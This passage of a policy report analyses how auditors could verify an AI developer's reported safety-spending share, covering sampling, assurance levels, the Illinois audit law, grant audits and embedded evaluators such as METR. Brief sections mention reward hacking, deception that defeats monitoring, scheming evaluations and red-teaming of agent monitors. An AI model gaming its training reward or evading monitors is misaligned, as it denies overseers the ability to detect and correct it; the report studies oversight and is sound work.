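The amount of testing depends on how far a developer's reported spending exceeds the legal minimum. An attester would need to test only 18 selections for a developer that reported $1,200 million, but 303 for one that reported $1,010 million. At exactly the $1,000 million minimum, the attester would have to test everything because there is no tolerable error. A spending minimum also gives developers a reason to spend just over it, where their figures are hardest to attest.

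This assumes that the attester recognises every misclassified item it examines. If it recognises only a fraction d of them, the detectable misclassified spending is d × E, so the error that 78 clean selections can exclude rises from $40 million to $40 million / d.

| Misclassified items the attester recognises | Error that 78 clean selections exclude | Safety share if the error is that large | Chance of finding nothing when the error is $40 million |
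|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40 million | 10.0% | 5% |
| Half | $80 million | 9.6% | 22% |
| One quarter | $160 million | 8.8% | 47% |

An attester who recognises only a quarter of errors may do the same work as one who recognises them all and find none, but still cannot rule out a safety share of 8.8 percent. The overstated post-training run in the worked example was an error of exactly this size.

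The calculation assumes that the ledger contains all the reported safety spending and that the attester never objects to spending that really was on safety. It also assumes that misclassified items are wholly misclassified, which is the hardest case for a sampler because the errors are then concentrated in the fewest dollars. Finally, it assumes that the total research budget of $10 billion is correct. Sampling from the safety ledger cannot test this, because research missing from the total would not be in the safety ledger either.

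The assumption most likely to fail is that the attester has the same independent chance, d, of recognising each error. If it held, a larger sample could make up for weak expertise, and 156 selections at a d of one half, or 312 at one quarter, would restore the $40 million limit. But attesters tend to miss errors of a particular kind. About 18 of the 78 selections fall within the $240 million credited from the post-training run, so the attester is certain to test it. An attester who accepts that half of the examples account for half of the cost will accept it all 18 times. Because d is zero for that kind of error, no sample is large enough to detect it.

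In the Journal of Accountancy article, AICPA staff stress that a review uses the same kind of evidence as an examination, though the amount the practitioner needs may differ. Separating the levels this way works when the practitioner can interpret the evidence, but is awkward when they can't. With only 20 selections, an expert who recognised every error could rule out errors totalling about $156 million. That is slightly better than an attester who recognises a quarter of errors could do with 78 selections, even though the larger engagement would look more like an examination.

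The attester's technical competence therefore determines how much assurance a report on a safety share actually provides, whatever level the report names. Before relying on an attester's signature, a regulator could estimate d by giving attesters a set of projects that experts had already classified and counting the errors they caught.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a different scale for audits of a developer's safety and security, not its spending. Each of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) specifies how long an audit lasts, what the auditor can see, and what kinds of deception the audit could miss.

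| Level | Duration | Access relevant to a safety share | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Staff list and company statements | Any intentional concealment | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
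| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounting and power to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs | Completely new evasion techniques | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor could not attest to a safety share because that level provides no compute records. At AAL-2, an auditor with those records and access to staff could test how the developer had classified a sample of its work, but would be assuming that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues think higher levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A spending minimum would create such incentives, which points to AAL-3. Their example of an AAL-3 conclusion is that compute accounting confirms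 there are no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. An attester would want much the same assurance about the total research budget.

They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, and both forecasts depended on investment starting soon. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that. For a developer with a $10 billion research budget, even the expensive levels would probably cost less than 0.1% of that budget, so money would not be the main obstacle.

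The AAL labels differ from those used in accounting. AAL-1 is called limited assurance, as a review is in accounting, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such engagements would not count as audits under some standards elsewhere. AAL-2 is called "moderate assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality notes is also the PCAOB's older name for the limited assurance in a review. A report offering moderate assurance on a safety share could therefore be based on months of technical work inside the company, or on some questions and comparisons by an accountant.

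An examination and a review can address the same figure with different amounts of evidence, whereas moving up the AALs also widens the audit from one AI system to the whole company. An AAL-2 auditor gets much better technical access than an accountant ordinarily would, but an accountant performing an examination has to consider deliberate misstatement, which an AAL-2 auditor largely assumes has not occurred. An auditor attesting to safety spending would need that technical access and would also have to consider deliberate misstatement.

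### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The act applies to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

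Under Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with "this Section", which deals with the developer's published safety framework, its reports on new models, and false statements about risk. The audit does not cover spending. It also excludes the rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act.

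Section 10 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so an audit could cover a safety share indirectly. If a developer committed in its framework to spending 10 percent of its research budget on safety, the auditor would presumably have to check whether it had. Dean and Larsen suggested making compute disclosures through the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and the Illinois law would add an outside audit. The law could also discourage developers from making spending commitments, because failing to comply with a framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

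The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists and explains any material deviations, gives any recommendations, assesses internal controls and describes the methods used. The Act does not name a level of assurance, but a statement on whether the developer complied seems closer to the positive opinion in an examination than to the negative conclusion in a review. Agreed-upon procedures would be a poor fit because they produce no conclusion.

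The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired such experts before could cite that experience. The Act does not specify how many experts must work on the audit, what they must examine, or whether one of them must sign.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the state Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in an earlier draft of the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. Amendments then clarified who could act as an auditor. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without established national standards.

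The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the AICPA's rules for auditing private companies' financial statements, which are mostly about ledgers and balances. Those rules include a section on compliance audits, but it is for audits that also follow government auditing standards and a government requirement for an opinion on compliance. The Act does not mention government auditing standards.

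The AICPA's attestation standards fit the task better. O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* lists a section on compliance attestation, AT-C 315, which practitioners use alongside the rules for examinations. AT-C 315 does not allow a review of compliance, so an accountant who followed it and gave a conclusion would have to give reasonable assurance. But accountants distinguish attestation standards from auditing standards, and using the AICPA's standards would also mean that only certified public accountants could sign, which the Act does not require.

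Government auditing standards are another candidate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the generally accepted government auditing standards, whose name differs from the Illinois phrase only by the word "government". They cover performance audits, in which auditors compare what an organisation did with what it should have done, explain the difference and recommend improvements. That is close to the report Illinois requires, and performance auditors need not be accountants. But the Illinois legislators left out "government", and the auditors are private parties working for private companies.

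ISAE 3000 would let a technical organisation do the work if it had equivalent rules on ethics and quality, though Illinois legislators probably didn't have an international standard in mind. The phrase "best practices" is even looser and could include Brundage and colleagues' proposals or whatever AI evaluators have been doing.

For an accounting firm, the most sensible reading is an examination under the AICPA's attestation standards, because it has a defined level of assurance and established rules for evidence. For a technical organisation, a performance audit is the closest match to the report the Act describes. Both readings are defensible, so two developers could obey the same law with audits that differ in who signed them and how much evidence they required. The choice could matter in court, because a developer that fails to obtain an audit "as required" faces the same civil penalties.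 But only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties, and the first audits are not due until 2028, so developers and their auditors will probably choose the standards for the first round themselves.

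## What financial auditors can and cannot verify

An accounting firm attesting to the developer's $1,040 million would find much of the work familiar. Companies in every industry overstate prices, record costs in the wrong year and split shared expenses in their own favour, and accountants have standard checks for all of this. But most of the developer's entries also depend on what its researchers were trying to find out, which accountants are not trained to judge.

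### The accountant's procedures

The accountant could start with the $10 billion of total research spending. A developer with audited financial statements already publishes a research and development expense, so the accountant can reconcile the two figures and ask the developer to explain every difference. This can reveal research missing from the total, but it would not reveal research chips that the developer recorded as a cost of serving customers, because they would be missing from both figures. The accountant would therefore also compare the chip logs with expense accounts outside research.

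For the $50 million of grants, the accountant picks entries from the ledger and traces each one to a signed agreement and a bank transfer. The transfer date determines which year the payment belongs to. The accountant should also find out who controls the recipient and what it does with the money. If a nonprofit spends its grant on the developer's cloud service, some of the money returns to the developer.

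Payroll is harder to verify. Suppose the $200 million for safety staff covers 400 people at an average cost of $500,000. The accountant can match their names to personnel files and recalculate their pay, but still has to establish how they spent the year. If a fifth of their time went to other work, the entry is $40 million too high, which is the developer's whole margin over the legal minimum. Time records are good evidence if staff fill them in each week, but not if a manager fills them in every December. The accountant can check time records against records that were not made for the attestation, such as calendars and logs of who changed which code.

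Calculating the cost of using the developer's own chips takes more arithmetic. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, so a year's use costs $10,000 for the chip plus $5,000 for power and buildings. At 7,500 hours a year, that is $2 an hour, and the 150 million hours used for safety experiments cost $300 million. The developer in the worked example reached $500 million by charging a list price of about $3.33 an hour. It could have reached the same total less visibly by assuming that the safety team's chips wear out in two years and its other chips in four. An accountant who recalculates the hourly cost would probably catch either method.

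These checks are of little use if staff can relabel a project afterwards, so the accountant also tests the controls over project codes, the labels that assign each cost to safety or to something else. The accountant follows a few projects from proposal to final report, checks who can create or change a code, and looks closely at late changes. If $60 million of work moved from product research to safety in the second half of December, the accountant would ask who requested the move and why. Good controls let the accountant test fewer individual projects, but they show only that staff followed the developer's labelling rules, and those rules may be bad.

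Near the end of the engagement, the accountant asks senior managers to state in writing that they have supplied all the records, disclosed known errors and not relabelled projects to reach the minimum. The statement adds little evidence, because a dishonest manager would sign it too. But signing makes it harder for managers to blame a false figure on a misunderstanding, and a refusal to sign would cast doubt on everything else they had told the accountant.

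### Where accounting becomes research judgement

Suppose a project in the ledger costs $12 million and aims to stop models from exploiting flaws in the program that scores their answers during training. The accountant can confirm the salaries, the chip hours and the date a manager approved recording it as safety spending. The research might make future models less likely to deceive the people training them, but it would probably also improve training for mathematics and programming, which is worth a lot of money to the developer. If the criteria count only projects whose main purpose is safety, someone has to read the experiments and decide whether this one qualifies, which the accountant's procedures don't cover.

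Every entry in the developer's report has a similar boundary.

| Entry | What an accountant can settle from records | What takes technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Employment, pay, recorded hours | Whether their tasks were safety research |
| Compute for safety experiments | Chip hours and cost per hour | Whether the experiments addressed safety |
| Part of a post-training run | Total cost, and chip time for each dataset if the developer logged it | Which training examples concern safety |
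| Outside grants | Recipient, amount and date | Whether the funded research qualifies |
| Security | Contracts and payments | How much of the protection is against misuse |

An accountant can still catch some misclassification without understanding the research. For example, a team might describe a project as interpretability work in the safety ledger but request chips for it to "speed up training". Anyone who read both documents would see the contradiction. Comparing documents would not reveal the misclassification if the developer kept its paperwork consistent.

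Legislators could also write criteria that depend less on judgement. A rule might count only projects that the developer had entered in a safety register before work on them began. An accountant could check this by comparing dates, but somebody would still have to judge which projects belonged in the register.

### Audits of US federal grants

Accountants have long attested to whether money was spent on its required purpose. In the United States, organisations that spend large amounts of federal money, including state agencies, universities and housing authorities, must have a yearly "single audit" that covers their federal grants together. The auditor, usually from an accounting firm or a state audit office, tests and gives an opinion on whether the organisation met the conditions of its main grants, including limits on what the money could pay for.

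In 2007, federal inspectors general and state auditors published the National Single Audit Sampling Project, which estimated the quality of single audits. Unlike earlier reviews, it used a random sample, examining the auditors' working papers for 208 of 38,523 audits. The project's director presented the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Hugh M. Monaghan* (Monaghan, 2007).

| Federal money the organisation spent | Audits reviewed | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
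|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 96 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to just under $50 million | 112 | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| Estimate for all audits | 208 | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

An unacceptable audit usually had such serious gaps that nobody could rely on the auditor's opinion about at least one major programme. The most common problem, found in 48 percent of the large audits and 60 percent of the others, was that the files did not show that the auditor had completed all the required compliance testing. The reviewers gave no credit for undocumented work, so some of these auditors may have done the tests but kept poor notes. In 22 of the 208 audits, auditors had also left out findings that belonged in their reports.

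Monaghan said that most of the deficiencies stemmed partly from a lack of due professional care, which means ordinary diligence such as planning the work, assigning competent staff and following the standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found similar problems in the 1980s, when many auditors did not understand why they had to test compliance. GAO's *Single Audit Quality* (2007) warned that such audits could give "a false sense of assurance".

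In *David Costello Statement*, Costello (2007), speaking for the association of state boards that license accountants, preferred to judge the results by dollars covered rather than by number of audits. He found it encouraging that acceptable audits covered 92.9 percent of the federal money in the sample. But large audits were heavily overrepresented in the sample. If the results for each size group hold for all the audits in that group, acceptable audits covered about 87 percent of the money, which is still much higher than the percentage of audits that were acceptable.

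A developer with a billion dollars of safety spending would resemble the large grant recipients, whose auditors did better. Those auditors also had a government guide to what they should test in the most common programmes, and attesters of safety spending would not have one. Even so, almost a quarter of the large audits were unacceptable, and the most common failure did not involve a difficult technical judgement.

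It is hard to know whether single audits have improved because, according to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024), nobody has carried out another government-wide review since 2007. A law passed in December 2024 provides for regular reviews, but by February 2026 the White House budget office had given no update on choosing an agency to lead the next one. The inspector general for the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2026) checked 51 recent single audit packages and failed only one, though it found at least one deficiency in 23, most often lateness. These were desk reviews of the submitted reports, so they would miss most of the kinds of problems found in 2007, which were in the working papers. The inspector general also cautions against applying the results to other audits.

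The auditors of those 51 organisations did report 97 cases of significant noncompliance. Of these, 46 were repeats of problems that auditors had reported in earlier years and the organisations had failed to fix.

### Certified claims for EU research grants

European Union research grants are a closer comparison because the money pays for research. Recipients claim back their costs, and larger claims need an independent auditor's certificate. Guidance from the European Commission, which runs the programmes, also describes a certificate for the method a recipient uses to calculate staff and overhead costs. For claims under the programme that began in 2007, the auditor performed only agreed-upon procedures.

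In its annual report for 2010, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, rated this certification "partially effective". It recommended that the Commission tell certifying auditors about ineligible costs they had missed, to make them more aware of the rules. Of the 61 interim and final research payments the Court tested for that year, 48 contained at least one error. The Court did not limit its sample to certified claims, so this is not a failure rate for certificates.

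Most of the errors were small relative to the claims. By the end of 2010, the Commission's own audits of the 2002–2006 programme had covered about €2.2 billion of costs and found €91 million ineligible, or 4.2 percent. A 4.2 percent error in the developer's report would be about $43 million, just enough to put the developer below the legal minimum.

The European Court of Auditors also sorted the errors by type. Of the 37 errors in research payments that it could quantify, 36 concerned eligibility, meaning whether the cost qualified under the rules. One concerned accuracy, and none concerned whether the cost had occurred. Eligibility is a broad category that includes mistakes in calculating pay, so these counts don't clearly show that accountants handle payments well and classification badly. In its 2018 report on Horizon 2020, the programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, the Court noted that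 personnel costs accounted for 68 percent of the adjustments after the Commission's first audits. The causes included miscounted working hours, incorrect pay and missing timesheets.

Such errors have persisted through several attempts to simplify the rules. According to Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish information service on EU research funding, the Court's results for 2024 showed measurable errors in 26 of 99 research projects and errors in staff costs in 24. Some recipients were still using the previous programme's method to calculate pay. Four transactions broke the rule that a cost must be connected with the project and necessary for it. Two of these involved conferences that were unrelated to the project or included unnecessary social activities, which an accountant can spot without knowing any science.

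None of the errors in that summary involved judging whether genuine research was the right kind of research. Under Horizon 2020, at least three independent experts assessed each proposal before the Commission funded it, so the auditors could take the project's purpose as given and check the costs. An AI developer chooses its own projects, and no outsider would have assessed them unless the law required it. Advance assessment is also imperfect, since the Horizon 2020 experts spent an average of 5.6 hours on each evaluation, which the European Court of Auditors considered too little to read a proposal thoroughly and assess it well.

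The Commission is now trying to avoid much of the cost checking by paying fixed sums for agreed work, which shifts attention to what a project did. As of the Court's report on 2024, the Commission had not completed its technical reviews of finished projects, so it had reduced the checking accountants need to do but had not yet shown that it could assess the research.

### Assurance of the EU Taxonomy

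The EU Taxonomy comes closest in form to a safety share. It is a legal list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable, with technical criteria for each. Among other figures, a company reports the percentage of its capital spending that went to activities that meet the criteria. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to one environmental goal, do no significant harm to the others and meet minimum social safeguards.

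An accountant can easily trace the cost of a new power station. For several kinds of power station, the criteria also limit life-cycle emissions to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The accountant needs an engineer to measure the emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much an interpretability project contributes to safety.

Assurance of Taxonomy figures has quickly become common. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, independent auditors had assured the disclosures of 83 of 307 non-financial companies (27 percent), but only seven received reasonable assurance. KPMG (2025) found that 88 percent of companies in a different sample had commissioned an audit, a steep rise from the year before, as limited assurance became mandatory under new EU reporting rules.

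KPMG also found that most companies still did not disclose all the qualitative information the rules require. Since only 12 percent reported no audit, more than a third of the sample must have been audited and still made incomplete disclosures. The two surveys are evidence that companies will buy assurance on technically defined spending. They are very weak evidence that the assurance works, because neither measured how often an assured percentage was wrong and both firms sell this kind of assurance.

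Some of the difficulty comes from the criteria. PwC (2026) reports that changing rules and conflicting legal interpretations make financial institutions' figures hard to compare. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* notes that some companies struggle to produce detailed enough evidence that an activity meets the technical criteria. A company may therefore report a low share of qualifying activity because it lacks documents, even if the activity would qualify. AI developers could have the same problem with small, poorly documented safety projects.

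The EU has since reduced how much companies must classify. According to the website Ciferi, a January 2026 act lets non-financial companies skip assessing activities that contribute less than 10 percent of a figure. An equivalent exemption for AI research would cover all of Anthropic's 6 percent.

### Accountants compared with engineers and consultants

Researchers can also compare types of attester in sustainability reporting, because companies have long been able to choose between accounting firms and engineering or environmental consultancies. They have mostly had to judge the quality of the attesters' work from published documents.

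*Assurance Statement Practice in Environmental, Social and Sustainability Reporting* (O'Dwyer and Owen, 2005) examines 41 assurance statements from reports shortlisted for a sustainability reporting award. Accountants tended to give cautious, limited conclusions about whether the data were accurate. Consultants offered higher levels of assurance and said more about the company's performance. The consultants' statements are more useful if the consultants had evidence for them, but a reader cannot tell from the statement whether they did.

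Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012), in *Evidence of Assurance Enhancing the Quality of Voluntary Environmental Disclosures*, scored Australian companies' environmental disclosures against an index. Companies with assurance scored higher than those without it, but scores did not differ significantly between companies assured by accountants and those assured by consultants. A company scores higher on this kind of index by disclosing more, so it could score well with false figures.

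Companies also do not choose their assurers at random. In *Assurance on Sustainability Reports*, Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009) studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries and found that companies were more likely to choose an accounting firm in countries whose legal traditions give more weight to employees and other stakeholders. Industry probably also matters. Suppose an oil company hires engineers because its leaks are hard to measure, while a bank hires its usual accountants to check its electricity bills. The oil company's report will probably contain more errors even if its engineers are excellent. Researchers can adjust for country, size and industry, but they can rarely see how good a company's data were before the assurer arrived.

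These three studies offer little evidence that accountants are better than technical firms at assuring sustainability reports, and no evidence that they are worse. None of the studies measured how many errors each type of assurer caught. A regulator could measure this for AI spending by testing both types on the same set of already classified projects.

### AI assurance by accounting firms

Accounting firms already attest to some controls at AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality under the AICPA's attestation standards. In January 2025, Anthropic also obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, from Schellman Compliance, an affiliate of an accounting firm. The standard covers policies, responsibilities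 and risk assessment, and a developer can meet it regardless of what share of its budget goes to safety.

The largest firms have since moved into assurance of AI systems themselves. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing such services, and PwC launched one called Assurance for AI that year. Much of the demand comes from businesses that use AI in lending, recruitment or customer service and want an outsider to test how they govern it. The firms use technology-risk teams, in which systems auditors and data scientists work with accountants.

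Such a team would be well suited to testing whether a developer's chip logs are complete, or whether the software that sorts research jobs works as described. Judging the $12 million project on training flaws requires experience in training large language models, which a data scientist who has spent ten years testing credit models may not have. People with that experience can usually earn far more at the developers.

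### The case for accounting firms

Accounting firms have several advantages over a small research group. They already work under attestation standards, and in a large firm a second partner often reviews important work before anyone signs. Their professional insurance may compensate a user who relied on a wrong report. Each of the four largest firms also employs more than 200,000 people, so it could send staff to several developers at the same time after the year ends. The single audits show that standards and licences do not guarantee diligence, but a new profession of AI attesters would need years to build even the safeguards that do work.

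In the worked example, accountants could have caught the developer from the ledger alone, because pricing compute at cost puts its safety spending below the legal minimum, whatever the post-training run was for. A financial audit is therefore worth paying for, despite the main objection that accountants would certify the ledger and miss whether the spending was for safety.

The developer would learn from the audit, though, and the next year it could price its compute correctly, pay its grants on time, and move $200 million of product research into projects with safety titles and consistent paperwork. An accountant working alone would probably accept these figures, so catching the easier errors could push developers towards misclassification that accountants cannot detect. A clean report would then do some harm by giving a regulator that trusted it less reason to investigate further.

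An accounting firm could limit its opinion to cost, timing and the division of shared expenses, and state that it had accepted the developer's classification of each project. This would be honest, and the firm's present staff could do the work well, but a regulator could not use the opinion alone to decide whether a developer had obeyed the law. To give an opinion on the safety share, the firm would have to bring in machine-learning researchers and rely on their judgement for the part of the figure most open to abuse.

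## What technical auditors can and cannot verify

Suppose the developer does relabel product research as safety work the following year, and it makes up $200 million of the $500 million reported for safety experiments. The experiments are now correctly priced and the paperwork is consistent, but a technical auditor (a non-government evaluator with machine-learning expertise) could read the experiments themselves and might well object to the label. By late 2026 several organisations with this expertise were working inside AI developers, but almost none of their work concerned spending.

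### How an expert would test a project

An auditor would naturally start with the compute log. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the entry for each research job links to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn. The auditor needs these links because a small safety job can launch an agent that goes on to run much larger experiments for another team. The auditor also has to be able to query the database directly, because a developer that exports the records itself can leave out unfavorable ones.

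The auditor can sample the log by chip hour, as monetary-unit sampling selects dollars from a ledger. Dean and Larsen suggest a similar method for choosing perhaps 30 project descriptions to publish. In the example, two fifths of the safety compute is mislabelled, so 30 selections would include about 12 from mislabelled jobs, and the chance of including none is less than one in a million. Even an expert with only an independent one-in-four chance of recognising each mislabelled selection would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

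Measuring the amount of mislabelled compute is harder. In a sample of 30 selections, 12 of them mislabelled, the weaker expert would catch about three and estimate the total at $50 million. An expert who recognised all 12 could say only that the total was probably between $110 million and $290 million. Estimating it to within $20 million either way would take almost 600 selections.

For each selected job, the expert reads the code and the experiment records, because a manager may have written the project description with an auditor in mind, while researchers write code to get results. In the $12 million project to stop models exploiting flaws in the program that scores their answers, a team worried about deception would probably test whether the trained model still cheats when given a new opportunity. A team improving a product might look only at mathematics and programming scores. If the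 records cover 40 experiments and the only test for cheating dates from the last week of the project, the expert has good reason to doubt the safety label.

This step requires access to code, training data and results, and sometimes to the model itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, who warned that reproducing a test may require a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). She also said that the software around a model can change how well it performs. Developers guard all of this closely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

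Some records will not exist. Dean and Larsen's log omits transcripts of model use under a "zero data retention" arrangement, in which the company does not store the text. An auditor could see who used the model and how much, but not why.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the auditor chooses whom to interview and can speak to junior researchers without their managers. Questions about particular events, such as who asked for a result or what the team did when the project's label changed, are more reliable than general ones. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Researchers would probably be no better at estimating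 what percentage of their year they spent on safety.

The expert can also compare a project's stated purpose with how its results were used. If a method from the safety team went straight into the next commercial model and no safety evaluation ever used it, that suggests the project was product research. It doesn't prove this, because good safety methods belong in commercial models too. To trace how results were used, the auditor would need the code history and the settings of later training runs, some of which may not exist until months after the auditor has to sign. The auditor can therefore use last year's projects as evidence. If most of a team's earlier safety work was used only in product training, the auditor should check more closely whether the team's current projects are labeled correctly.

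### How far experts would agree

Two experts could read all the records of the $12 million project, agree on every fact in them, and still classify it differently. One might count it as safety research because a model that cheats on its training is showing an early form of deception. The other might say that any company selling a programming assistant would have paid for the same work. They disagree about what the developer would have done without a safety motive, which the records do not show.

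Nobody appears to have published a study in which several experts sorted the same AI projects into safety and capability work, but a 2021 experiment tested how consistently machine-learning researchers judge each other's work in general. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, and the committees reached different decisions on 23 percent of them. The committees were judging quality, which may be more subjective than purpose. But the researchers who submitted the papers had no legal minimum to meet and little reason to disguise what their research was for.

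A study of attesters would also have to report agreement carefully, because most AI research is plainly not safety work. Suppose two experts sort 100 projects and each labels ten as safety, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 projects, which sounds good. But if they had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

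kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In this case, 15 projects got a safety label from at least one expert, and the experts agreed on only a third of them. A regulator that wanted to test attesters on already classified projects would run into the same disagreement, because it would need experts to agree on the correct answers.

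Experts have publicly disagreed over how much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research is due to AI. METR attributed roughly 80 percent to AI but called that figure substantially uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips for experiments. After accounting for this, Tadepalli put AI's share below half, though without access to the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. But much of the gap comes from how METR and Tadepalli divided credit between two inputs that work together. An attester would have to make the same sort of choice when dividing a mixed project between safety and capability.

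One practical response is to have two experts classify each sampled project separately and publish their disagreements. If both accepted $840 million of a reported $1,040 million as safety spending and they disagreed about the remaining $200 million, the safety share would be between 8.4 and 10.4 percent. If the required minimum were 10 percent, the attester could not give a clean opinion until someone had clarified the criteria.

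### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At least one outside team now has the access these tests require. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

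Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

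METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was meant to include a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data, including data on training compute and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

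Bot Mutiny gives no reason, and it may have been an innocent one, such as lack of time. But only weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that embedded evaluators would monitor key metrics such as those it had just published, which included its compute allocation. No outside evaluator appears to have verified the 6 percent figure since.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. None appears to have a mandate to check OpenAI's spending or compute allocation. Giving them one before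 OpenAI's 20 percent pledge runs out in July 2027 could be useful.

Most of these organisations have more experience testing models than examining research projects. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes an assessment of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. An evaluator can do such work well without asking why a team ran an experiment or what it cost.

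Some of technical auditors' skills would apply directly to verifying safety spending. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor could attack the software that sorts research jobs in the same way, using a test few accountants could design, by submitting capability experiments disguised as safety work and counting how many it classifies as safety.

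### What METR's reviews caught and missed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of how technical auditors handle a developer's claims. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had left out of its argument the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research but cannot yet fully automate it. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

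An accountant could have caught the missing response by recounting the survey, but finding the gap in the argument required someone who understood AI research. An attester of safety spending would need to be able to do both, and to be willing, as METR was, to reject inadequate evidence for a conclusion they believed.

METR's next review, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's August report and the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,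 METR thought monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Most importantly for an attester, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

That is an admission that its detection rate, the d in the sampling example, might be low. Financial auditors are not usually this frank in their reports about their own ability to find errors, and a regulator would value such an admission in an attestation report.

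In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had set the threshold itself and METR had seen extensive private data, so even an expert with good access can find that a criterion doesn't give a definite answer.

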